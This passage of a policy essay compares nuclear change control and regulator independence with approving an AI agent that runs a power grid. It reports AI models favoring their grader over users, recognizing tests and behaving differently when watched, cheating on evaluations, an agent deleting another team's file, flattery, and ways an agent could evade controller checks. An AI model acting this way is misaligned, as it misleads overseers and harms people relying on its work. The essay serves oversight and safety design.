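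Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The model may learn to satisfy the grader instead of learning to do the task well. Højmark and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and taught each one that its grader favored one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run more often chose the behavior the grader favored.

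This experiment does not show how a finished product would behave, because the models lacked the safety training that normally follows and the researchers created the conflict on purpose. But it suggests that the tendency can grow during ordinary training without anyone intending it. An AI developer might accidentally produce something similar to the software that Volkswagen's engineers wrote to recognize emissions tests.

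METR found related behavior in a real evaluation. Its August 2026 report on a security incident involving OpenAI's agents concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation calculated their scores. Motives are hard to establish from an agent's records, and METR was cautious about them. The finding is still relevant because an approving body's examination is also a high-stakes evaluation.

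The 3/*n* rule does not apply if an agent can tell an examination from real work, because even a million clean trials would bound only its failure rate in examinations. The same concern applies to step 2, because the agent may have learned only what controllers approve of.

Another possibility is to train the agent to behave well everywhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports some success with this at Anthropic. In experiments on older Claude models, researchers trained a model to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas. Its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though the training was quite different from the test. Training on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

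Training directly on cases like those in the test worked less well, improving the model's score on that test but not its behavior in separate audits. A good score is therefore weak evidence if the developer has trained the agent on similar cases. The approving body should keep some of its tests secret and ask the developer what the agent was trained on.

Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less hopeful. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developer intends, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed only that some training carries over to new situations. The important question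 for the grid is whether anyone can predict which good behavior will carry over from step 2 to step 3, and at present it seems that nobody can do so reliably.

### Getting evidence from the next step itself

The company could answer many of these objections by trying step 3 on a very small scale. The approving body can safely let the agent act alone and observe what it does, as long as the agent can move only 10 megawatts at a time and the grid can easily absorb its mistakes. ONR similarly recommends that AI in nuclear plants start under strict controls, which companies may relax as they learn which ones are unnecessary.

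The company should not be able to choose easy cases for the trial, so a separate program could pick one command in ten at random to go through without a controller's approval, and the agent would not know which. The 72 unsupervised commands a day would cover the same mix of conditions as the supervised ones. After six weeks without a bad command, the company could rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 this way would take more than eleven years, so the company would still have to rely mostly on the checking program for safety.

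If the agent can't tell which commands a controller will check, it is also harder for it to behave well only on those. However, if nine commands in ten still go to a controller, the agent may behave as if they all do. The body could gradually increase the share that doesn't go to a controller and look for any change in the commands the agent proposes. It could also follow Korbak and colleagues and have testers run a deliberately hostile version of the agent against the checking program on a simulator.

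Interpretability might eventually offer a more direct check. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers found patterns inside the model associated with recognizing a test. Suppressing some of these patterns made the model misbehave more often in some scenarios. An approving body could ask for the same experiment on the grid agent and treat a large change in behavior as a reason to distrust its test results. A small change would be weaker evidence in their favor, because the researchers might have missed the relevant patterns. None of these methods yet gives a failure rate that an engineer could use in a risk assessment.

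Monitoring the agent after approval could also quickly show the body that it had underestimated the risk. Suppose it approves the agent on the assumption that one command in 100,000 is bad, but the true rate is one in 1,000. At 720 commands a day, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one bad command will appear within about four days. If reviewers recognize it and the limits have kept the damage small, the body can withdraw its approval before much harm is done.

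Monitoring works best when mistakes are frequent enough to notice and small enough to survive. Each increase in the agent's authority makes its mistakes harder to survive. If the agent controls 10 megawatts, reviewers can study its first bad command and learn from it, but at step 4 the first bad command might black out the city.

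## Keeping an approval valid when the software changes

The fifth premise is that approval can keep up with changes to the software. Suppose the grid company spends 14 months collecting 300,000 clean commands, and the approving body then agrees to give the agent more authority. By then the developer has probably replaced the model, so the record describes software that is out of date.

Reactors also change, though more slowly than software. Over several decades an owner replaces pumps, moves pipes and rewrites procedures, and the NRC could not review every change in advance. The agency relies on change control, the rules for which changes an owner may make alone and which need new approval.

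### What a reactor's owner may change alone

The NRC judges a change against the plant's licensing basis, the documents and commitments that the license is based on. These include the final safety analysis report, which the owner must keep up to date, and the technical specifications, which set limits on day-to-day operation, such as how long a reactor may run while one of its emergency generators is out of service. The technical specifications are part of the license itself, so an owner always needs a license amendment to change them.

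Most other changes come under Section 50.59 of the federal regulations. According to the eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, a change counts only if it affects what equipment is designed to do, how it does it, or the analysis showing that it will work. Repainting a corridor would not count. The owner needs an amendment if a change would do any of eight things, illustrated here with simplified examples:

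1. Make an accident in the safety report more than minimally more frequent. A new controller might be likelier to cut off the reactor's main water supply.
2. Make important equipment more than minimally more likely to fail, as a less reliable backup pump would.
3. Make the consequences of an accident more than minimally worse. A valve that closes more slowly could let out more radioactive steam.
4. Make the consequences of an equipment failure more than minimally worse, for instance by sending more radioactive gas through a filter that might tear.
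5. Make possible a type of accident that the report does not cover. Running a hydrogen pipe through a room that had none could do this.
6. Let important equipment fail with a new result. If two pumps had separate controls and now share a computer, one fault could stop both.
7. Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the maximum temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel.
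8. Depart from the method of calculation in the safety report. The owner cannot switch to a more forgiving computer program to get a better answer, unless the NRC has approved that program for the purpose.

The word "minimal" dates from a rule published in the Federal Register (1999). The older rule required approval for anything that raised an "unreviewed safety question". Read strictly, that included even a tiny possible increase in risk.

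Industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2000 gives rough numbers for the new wording. An owner can generally treat an increase of less than 10 percent in an accident's frequency as minimal. For radiation doses, a change may add up to a tenth of the gap between the calculated dose and the limit. If the calculated dose is 5 rem and the limit is 25, one change may add 2 rem. The owner compares the next change with the plant as already modified, so that change may add a tenth of the remaining 18 rem. The dose can never reach the limit in this way, but seven changes would use up about half the margin. Accident frequencies have no such limit, and eight successive increases of almost 10 percent would double an accident's frequency.

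The owner makes all these judgments itself. It has to write down why each change needed no amendment and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. It keeps records of changes to the plant until the license ends, and records of procedure changes and tests for five years. NRC inspectors check a sample of the owner's evaluations and have their own guidance on applying the criteria, *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001).

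The system failed expensively at San Onofre in California. In 2010 and 2011 Southern California Edison replaced the plant's steam generators, in which hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water. The new generators differed from the old in several ways. The company obtained amendments for some related technical specifications but decided under Section 50.59 that the redesign itself did not need one. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked after less than a year of use, and inspectors found that thousands of tubes were worn. The manufacturer's computer program had badly underestimated how fast steam would flow between the tubes. The company closed the plant in 2013.

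The NRC's inspector general concluded in 2014 that the agency had missed a chance in 2009 to question the company's evaluation. A full review might also have missed the error, since reviewers would have started from the same calculations. But it would have made someone outside the company responsible for checking whether the new generators were equivalent to the old ones.

The licensing overhaul that the NRC proposed in July 2026 would give owners more freedom. Patel reports that it would let them use probabilistic risk assessment to show that an increase in risk is minimal. They could also change some calculation methods without approval if the NRC had approved their program for checking such methods. The chairman hoped the commissioners would consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

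### Amendments and hearings

An owner that needs an amendment sends the NRC a description of the change and an analysis of its safety. The staff review the request much as they would part of an original application. Anyone whose interests the amendment might affect can ask for a hearing, which could delay even an uncontroversial change by months.

In 1980 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC should have offered a hearing before it let the owner of Three Mile Island vent radioactive krypton from the damaged reactor. Congress responded with a law, signed in January 1983, that lets a license amendment take effect before any hearing if the NRC finds that it involves "no significant hazards consideration". To make this finding, the agency must conclude that the amendment would not significantly increase the probability or consequences of a known accident, create a new kind of accident, or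 significantly reduce a margin of safety. It normally publishes its proposed finding and allows 30 days for comments.

The finding determines only when the hearing happens. The staff must still decide whether the amended plant would be safe, and opponents can still get a hearing afterward. Together with Section 50.59, this creates three procedures. The owner can make a minimal change without approval. A larger change needs approval, but any hearing can come later. A significant change needs approval and, if someone objects, a hearing before it takes effect.

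An approving body for AI could copy this arrangement but would have to be careful about what it wrote into the license. The NRC now thinks that some changes requested at Vogtle to the most tightly controlled design information "may not have been important to safety". If the grid agent's license contained the full text of its instructions, the company would need an amendment even to correct the spelling of a power station's name.

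### Software in reactor protection systems

The equipment that shuts a reactor down in an emergency typically has four separate channels, each with its own sensors, and acts when at least two of them signal an emergency, so one broken sensor can't prevent a shutdown or cause one. Engineers built most American systems from analog electronics, whose parts fail one at a time and in fairly well-known ways.

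If all four channels run the same program, they also share its faults. A well-known example of this kind of common-cause failure is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after launch in June 1996. Its main and backup guidance computers ran identical software carried over from Ariane 4. That software already contained the fault, but the new rocket triggered it by building up sideways speed faster than the old one had. A number grew too large for the space the program allowed for it, and both computers shut down within a tenth of a second of each other.

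Using different programs helps, but less than one might expect. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, then ran each version a million times. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults were independent, because people tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. AI models learn from much of the same text, so a second model that checks the grid agent's commands may miss the same errors the agent does, even if another company developed it.

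Under a policy the NRC set in 1993, an applicant with a digital protection system must assume that a software fault disables it during each accident in the safety report, and show that the plant would cope. If the plant would not cope, the applicant needs a different way of doing the same job that the same fault is unlikely to affect. Operators also need separate controls in the main control room. In 2023 the commissioners allowed applicants to use risk assessments to justify other solutions.

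Two upgrades show how long this could take. Duke Energy applied on January 31, 2008, to install digital protection systems at its three Oconee reactors in South Carolina, and the NRC approved them on January 28, 2010. Duke also added separate equipment to start emergency cooling if the software failed. Pacific Gas and Electric applied in October 2011 to replace part of the protection system at Diablo Canyon. Its design combined two different technologies, partly to avoid a fault common to both. The NRC approved it in December 2016. By then the company had announced it would close the plant, and it apparently never installed the system.

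In 2018 the NRC's staff introduced a quicker route, in which they judge the design and the software development plan before the supplier has finished and tested the software. Inspectors then check that the supplier follows the plan. Constellation used this route in September 2022, when it applied to replace several analog systems at the Limerick nuclear plant in Pennsylvania with one digital system.

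Owners can install less important digital equipment under Section 50.59, but the first two criteria are hard to apply because engineers seldom have a reliable failure rate for software. Guidance from 2018 lets them make a qualitative judgment instead, based on the design's features, the quality of the development process and the equipment's operating history, though not for the main protection systems. This approach is harder to use for AI models, because a model's behavior is hard to predict from its design features, developers keep much of the development process secret, and each new model starts without an operating history.

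Even a minor software update can have unintended effects on a reactor. In March 2008 an engineer updated a computer on the business network of the Hatch plant in Georgia. When the computer restarted, it reset data on the plant's control network. The missing readings registered as a drop in water level, and safety systems shut the reactor down for two days.

### How fast models are replaced

In July 2026 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published a study of cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. The newest OpenAI model in the study was GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 followed, and on November 17 OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the company's safety tests of that model. That is three new versions in about four months, or roughly one every six weeks. Google moved faster that month. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record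 of how models perform on safety tests, dates three Gemini 4 models between November 10 and 18.

The next table compares several review periods for software with a new release every 40 days. It assumes that the grid company submits the newest version on the day each approval arrives. The version in use is therefore one review period old when approved and two review periods old when replaced.

| Review | Length | Versions released meanwhile | Age of the version in use |
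|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's GPT-6.2 tests | 14 days | None or one | 2 to 4 weeks |
| A three-month review | 90 days | 2 | 3 to 6 months |
| Oconee | 728 days | 18 | 2 to 4 years |
| Diablo Canyon | 1,883 days | 47 | 5 to 10 years |

The first row is the time between OpenAI's system card and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It may understate how long a full review takes, because it covers only one kind of test and AISI may have had the model earlier, but it shows that outsiders can produce useful results within weeks. The nuclear rows overstate how long it takes to review a software change alone, because both projects also involved new equipment.

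A faster review would only partly solve the problem, because collecting the evidence also takes time. The small trial of unconfirmed commands described earlier would take about six weeks, and another version would be out by the end. If the agent had to work through a winter and a summer peak before gaining more authority, about nine versions might appear before the body had anything to review.

The grid company could skip most versions and move to a new one once a year, but the body still needs a way to decide which changes the company can make in the meantime.

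### Five changes to the grid agent

A literal copy of Section 50.59 would work well for the program that checks the agent's commands, because engineers can compare its old and new versions line by line and test both at the limits. Only two of the eight criteria transfer easily to the agent itself. The company can tell whether it has altered a limit in megawatts and whether it has changed the method used to test the agent. The first four criteria need failure rates or consequences to compare. The fifth and sixth concern new kinds of failure, which are hard to recognize because nobody can list all the ways a model might go wrong.

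| Change | What a rule like 50.59 would catch | What it could miss | Possible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Perhaps nothing, if the tools and limits stay the same | Almost any change in behavior | New approval. The agent goes back to step 2 in the meantime. |
| A new tool | A new kind of action, such as restarting a line that has shut itself off | False data or hidden instructions that arrive through a tool that only reads | Approval for tools that act or that read text written by outsiders. The company can add simple numerical data itself. |
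| A changed prompt | Usually nothing | An effect opposite to the one intended | The company may make the change after a fixed set of tests and a period at step 2. The body checks a sample later. |
| Ten times as many copies | A larger possible mistake | Copies that react to one another | Approval. Until then, all copies share the old limits. |
| A changed environment | Nothing, if the rule covers only changes to the agent | Evidence that no longer applies | Limits shrink automatically. The company needs approval to restore them. |

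Prompt changes are the most tempting to treat as minor, because a prompt is only text and a company may want to adjust it every week. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on a set of security tasks, with instructions not to cheat that varied in strictness. The average rate of cheating fell from 33.0 percent to 8.5 percent under the strictest instructions, but it rose in four of the models. A grid company that added a warning to its agent's prompt might therefore get more of the behavior it warned against, and it would find out only by testing its own model.

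Copies are easier to deal with because their combined limit is simple to calculate. Ten copies, each limited to 150 megawatts an hour, could together move 1,500 megawatts in an hour, almost four times the example grid's reserve. Testing one copy would not show what happens if all ten make the same mistake.

The environment can change while the agent stays the same, as happened with the Ariane software. Suppose the company closes an old power station and its reserve falls from 400 to 250 megawatts. To stay in proportion, the agent's hourly limit would have to fall from 150 megawatts to about 94. The checking program could make this cut automatically by reading the current reserve.

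New weights are the hardest case. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. The experiment was artificial, since no developer would do this on purpose, but it shows that the size of a change to a model is a poor predictor of its effects.

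Ordinary updates have gone wrong too. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o with several changes that had each looked beneficial, but together they made the model flatter users so much that the company withdrew the update within days. The standard tests had looked good, and OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off.

Many updates are probably harmless. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's July study, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 test runs, GPT-5.5 in 54 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 60. These differences are small enough to be chance, so the three models may have been about equally prone to cheating. But if 5 percent of updates introduced a serious new fault that quick tests miss, a system updated nine times a year would have a 37 percent chance of getting at least one such fault that year.

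The body should therefore reverse the default in Section 50.59 for the agent. A reactor's owner may make a change without asking unless it meets one of the criteria. The grid company would have to ask about any change to the agent unless it was on a short list of permitted kinds, such as lowering a limit or correcting a name. The company could propose additions to the list as experience built up.

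### Approving every version again

The simplest option is to cancel the approval whenever anything changes. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a certificate tied to one version of an agent's code, one model and one version of the rules it was tested against, which becomes invalid if any of them changes. Software generates test situations from a structured description of an industry's regulations, and another AI model judges the results. In this design, an agent that passes 95 percent of the tests can go into use, and one that passes between 80 and 95 percent needs a person's approval.

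Such automatic tests could shorten a review to days. They are also good at catching dull but serious mistakes. At a Vietnamese bank, the paper's simulation showed that an agent had missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because it was dropping accents from customers' names.

Tuan and Sanyal's tests covered only 48 percent of a set of 125 regulatory requirements in finance, insurance and healthcare, while their own standard for a certificate is 95 percent. When run on agents with 25 planted faults, the tests detected 40 percent of the faults. A simpler method, which gave the AI model writing the tests loose extracts from the same material, detected 57 percent. This was a small pilot, and results varied with the model that wrote the tests. Still, an approving body that relied on a method like this for each new version would work quickly but miss most of the faults.

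Feng and colleagues propose that the holder of an autonomy certificate should normally repeat the whole procedure after a change to the agent or its environment. The issuer could move faster if the updates were minor and the new autonomy case was easy to approve. Changes that might invalidate a certificate include adding a tool that can alter a database and moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard.

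A reader of the technical specification would notice the change in both examples. Feng and colleagues don't say how the issuer would recognize a minor update to the model itself, which is the difficult part. Faster renewal seems reasonable for changes to the tools and limits in the table, but much less so for new weights.

### Staying on one version

The company could also keep the version that passed. For decades, reactors avoided the problem of changing software mostly by having no software in their protection systems. Keeping the same version lets the record grow, and it is the only option under which 14 months of clean commands are all evidence about the same agent.

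It can be hard to keep a model's behavior constant if the developer runs it. In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that serve Anthropic's Claude models made their answers worse, although the company had not changed the models. In the worst hour, one of the faults affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The grid company should therefore test its agent on the same few hundred situations every day and stop using it if its answers change.

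Developers also retire old models. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and withdrew it in October 2025, after 16 months. If a company had spent the first year gathering evidence for an approval, it could have used the approved model for only four months. To use it longer, the company would have needed a contract that kept the model available, or its own copy of the weights and the hardware to run them.

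The larger problem is that known faults stay in place during the review. Suppose engineers discover that the agent sends one bad command in every 10,000 because it misreads a certain sensor. The developer fixes this in a day, but the approving body takes 90 days to review the new version. At 720 commands a day, the old version would send six or seven more bad commands in that time. Installing the fix at once might be worse, since the new version could have an unknown fault.

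As a third choice, the company could reduce the agent's authority, either by blocking commands that depend on the faulty sensor or by going back to step 2 until the review is over. It should never need permission to do either. Waiting would then mean only some extra work for the controllers, provided there are still enough of them.

Security faults are more urgent, because an attacker can look for them and use them repeatedly. US reliability standards require operators of important grid control systems to check for new security patches at least every 35 days. Within another 35 days, they must install the patches or have a plan for managing the risk without them. A 90-day review would leave the company depending on such plans much of the time. Nuclear regulation allows reactor operators to depart from the license in an emergency if they must act at once to protect the public, no action the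 license allows would be enough, and a senior operator approves. The grid company could have a similar right to install an urgent security fix, with the agent limited to step 2 until the body had examined it.

### Approving the way updates are made

The body could examine the developer's procedure for making and testing updates instead of examining every update. The NRC's July proposal moves toward this approach for calculation methods, as does the quicker route Constellation used at Limerick. The US Food and Drug Administration already does something similar for medical devices that contain AI. Congress gave it the power in 2022, and it issued final guidance in December 2024. A manufacturer can describe the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. Once the agency approves this plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

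This works when the manufacturer knows what it will change. A company that makes software for reading X-rays, for example, might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner and test it on 5,000 images with known answers. But the developer of a general AI model changes many things at once for millions of users, including the grid company.

The results of one developer's procedure can also vary a lot. In early December 2026 Gray Swan, a security startup, published the rates at which 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating could mean tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using.

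| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Google's worst result is almost eight times its best, and even the two Gemini 4 models, dated six days apart, differ by a factor of more than two. These are separate products, not successive versions of one, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much a routine update would change the result. The tasks also didn't involve a power grid. Still, a body that had approved Google's procedure after seeing Gemini 4 Neon's result would have learned little about Google's other two models. OpenAI's two models had much closer results, which is encouraging, but two models from the same release are a small sample.

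Approving a procedure makes more sense for the parts the grid company controls. The company could submit a plan for changing the agent's prompt, with a fixed set of tests and a rule for restoring the old wording. The body would approve the plan once and inspect the records, much as the NRC does under Section 50.59.

### Authority that adjusts by itself

All these options treat approval as something the agent either has or lacks. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes recalculating an agent's authority, up or down, whenever something relevant changes. The agent's owner sets a ceiling, and software works out how much authority within it the current evidence supports.

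Shajari distinguishes between whether evidence is still valid and whether it applies to the present situation. A year of good results in calm weather is still valid evidence during a storm, but it doesn't apply. The system would record which evidence each permission depends on. If the wind rose above a set speed, the system would return the agent to step 2, because the permission for unconfirmed commands depends on calm-weather tests. It could restore the permission when the storm passed.

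The proposal also covers approved commands that have not yet taken effect. Each state of the agent's authority has a number, and each command carries the number in force when it was approved. Suppose the agent gets permission to move 40 megawatts under state 41, and a power station fails before the command takes effect. The system cuts the agent's limit and moves to state 42. The program at the switches then rejects the command because it carries the old number, and the command has to be approved again.

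Shajari, an independent researcher, tested this on a trading prototype with a simulated broker. The prototype cut and restored an agent's authority as intended and rejected outdated orders. The tests covered one kind of work, and Shajari does not claim that the method would prevent harm elsewhere. The method also works only if the system detects the change. Sensors can detect a storm or a new version number, but nothing would detect that an update had made the agent slightly more reckless.

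The system would also create a practical danger by taking authority away from the agent and giving its work to controllers when conditions were worst, such as during a storm. If the controllers had not managed the grid by hand for months, this could be more dangerous than leaving the agent in charge of something simple.

The approving body could use the idea by setting the ceiling on authority and the rules for lowering it, and letting the system apply both within seconds. People would still decide whether to raise authority to a level that the current version had never held.

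### Evidence that survives a new model

The best reason to hope the fifth premise holds is that much of the evidence for step 3 is not about the model. Studies of how much misplaced power the grid can absorb remain valid when the agent changes, as do the tests showing that the checking program blocks commands above 50 megawatts. If the limits are tight enough, the body only needs to know that the new agent is not much worse than the old one.

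The company could begin testing the new version before switching to it. For a few weeks, the new version would receive the same information as the old one and propose commands without sending them. Four or five days of proposals without a failure would be enough to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000. After the switch, the agent could start again at 10 megawatts and regain the rest of its old authority over the next two or three months, under rules agreed in advance. At that pace, upgrading once or twice a year looks manageable.

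Tests showing that the limits hold can go out of date when the model changes, because a more capable model is better at finding a way around them. AISI built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, in which its engineers had not planted any route for an attacker. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both broken through with their cyber safeguards turned off. It had also tested the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not list it among the successes. Equipment that contained one version of a model might not contain the next, so testers would have to attack the checking program again with every new model, even if the program itself had not changed.

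None of this helps much with step 4, which depends almost entirely on trusting the agent. The body would have to build that trust from the beginning for each new model, over at least a winter and a summer. With a release every six weeks, a model that the body had observed for a year would be about nine versions behind the latest.

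## Who would approve, and what makes the approver independent

The sixth premise is that an independent and capable body would make all these decisions about the grid agent, from its first limits to the examination of each new model. A fully independent regulator has no duty to promote what it regulates. Applicants cannot influence it with money, politicians cannot dictate its decisions, and it can establish the facts without relying on what an applicant chooses to tell it. A body can have some of these protections and lack others. The NRC, for example, has had no duty to promote nuclear power since it opened in 1975, but since 2025 it has lost much of its protection from the White House.

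### An agency that promoted what it licensed

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage companies to build nuclear power plants and to decide whether those plants were safe. The Detroit reactor was part of the commission's program of demonstration plants, so the commission was judging a project it had invited industry to propose.

Safety research suffered too. By the late 1960s utilities were ordering much larger reactors, and the commission's regulatory staff wanted to know whether emergency cooling would work after a big pipe broke, but the division that controlled the research was more interested in developing breeder reactors. When engineers in Idaho tested a small model of a reactor in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water never reached the core. The commission issued interim rules, and at the hearings that followed, some of its own experts testified that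 the rules were too lax. The final rules, issued in December 1973, lowered the temperature limit for the fuel's metal tubes by 100°F, to its present level.

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. It gave licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and promotion to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The separation has largely lasted. The NRC's latest mission statement puts more weight on efficiency and speed, but the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) believes it keeps the agency out of promotion.

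The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, is closer to the old arrangement. It belongs to the Department of Commerce, which exists largely to help American business. If CAISI had to approve the grid agent, its parent department would have an interest in the agent's sales. That would not guarantee leniency, since the same department forced two American models off the market in June 2026.

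### Who pays, and who chooses

The NRC gets most of its budget from the companies it regulates. It charges applicants roughly $300 for each hour of review, and the owner of an operating reactor pays about $5 million a year. This is less of a conflict of interest than it seems, because a utility cannot take its application to a more lenient regulator, and it pays for the review whether the NRC approves or rejects the application. Congress also decides how much the agency may spend.

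The greater danger comes when the applicant chooses the reviewer. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with more than 400 plants. Under the ordinary system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more honestly, and their plants cut their pollution. Since the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment cannot show which change mattered most.

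American grid companies already answer to a private body they did not choose, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). This nonprofit writes and enforces the reliability standards for large grids, including the 35-day rule for security patches. Electricity customers ultimately fund NERC through a charge on their suppliers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has to approve NERC's standards and can overturn its penalties. An approving body for the grid agent could be funded the same way and assign the testers itself.

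### The president and the commissioners

In June 2025 President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner whose term ran until 2029. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Michigan Public's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) reports that the e-mail dismissing him gave no reason, but that a White House spokeswoman said organizations work better when their leaders "are rowing in the same direction".

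The law allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Three Democratic senators objected in *Murray, Whitehouse, Heinrich Statement on Trump Firing NRC Commissioner Hanson* that the president needed such a cause. Hanson did not challenge the removal, so no court ruled on it.

In September 2025, the two remaining Democrats on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told a Senate committee that they might also be fired. *Dem NRC members warn they could be fired over safety decisions* (Portuondo and Camacho, 2025) reports that one of them, Matthew Marzano, thought he might lose his job if he refused, on safety grounds, to approve a reactor the administration favored. The chairman at the time, David Wright, confirmed that an Energy Department lawyer had told the NRC it would more or less "rubber-stamp" reactors approved by the Departments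 of Energy and Defense. Wright said the NRC had objected, but its October 2026 rule on demonstration reactors gives such approvals some weight.

None of this shows that any reactor has had an easier review. Both Democrats were still commissioners in May 2026, when they were due to testify on the agency's budget before the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026). The new chairman, Ho Nieh, defended the agency's autonomy in June, though *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* (Acharya, 2026) reports that he also wanted regulators to license reactors faster. But pressure of this kind is hard to detect from outside, because a commissioner who gave way to it would have little reason to say so.

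The legal protection weakened further on June 29, 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. The case concerned a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The justices held, six to three, that the president could fire her without giving a cause, and overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected members of such commissions. Chief Justice Roberts argued that officials who use the president's power must answer to the president, so that voters know whom to blame. He added that officials whom Congress shields from the president often become more subservient to Congress instead.

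*Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports that Justice Sotomayor's dissent named the NRC among the agencies likely to lose their independence. The ruling strictly covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service describes similar protections against removal at other agencies as being on "precarious legal footing". The main exception is the Federal Reserve, whose governors kept their protection in a separate ruling that day, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026).

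Under the ruling, a federal body overseeing AI could probably be free of the president's control or have the power to refuse a license, but not both. The majority left room for independent bodies that have no executive power, such as one that only investigates and informs Congress. But it counted writing binding rules and deciding cases against companies as executive power, and licensing is very similar.

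Political control can sometimes make a refusal easier. Elected politicians stopped the finished reactors at Shoreham and Kalkar. But a president who can order a refusal can also order an approval, or favor one company over another. Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor quoted by Clark and colleagues, recalls that FERC resisted the first Trump administration's efforts to favor coal in the electricity markets. She strongly doubts it would do so again.

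Other governments have more choice. Members of the French nuclear authority serve a single six-year term, and the government cannot dismiss them over a decision it dislikes. *Slaughter* is about federal officials, so an American state could also try to set up a protected commission for its own grid companies, unless federal law prevented it.

### The restrictions of June 2026

Federal control over AI releases began that same month without a licensing law. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary program for testing the most capable models. The order stated that nothing in the relevant section authorized "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

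Ten days later the government sent Anthropic a letter telling it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department used export controls, which limit foreigners' access to sensitive technology. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone to be sure of complying.

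In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic says the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company understood that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a program and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed found a few minor, previously known flaws, which Anthropic says other public models could also find. It also says that before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AISI and other testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a method that defeated them broadly.

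That is an interested party's account, and the government never published its evidence. But *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the center-left think tank Third Way, also concludes that the order did not follow from a systematic evaluation. Another company had found the weakness and told officials who had played no part in the earlier testing. The nuclear equivalent would be a competitor calling the White House about a leaking valve at a utility's plant, and the White House closing the plant without asking the NRC's inspectors.

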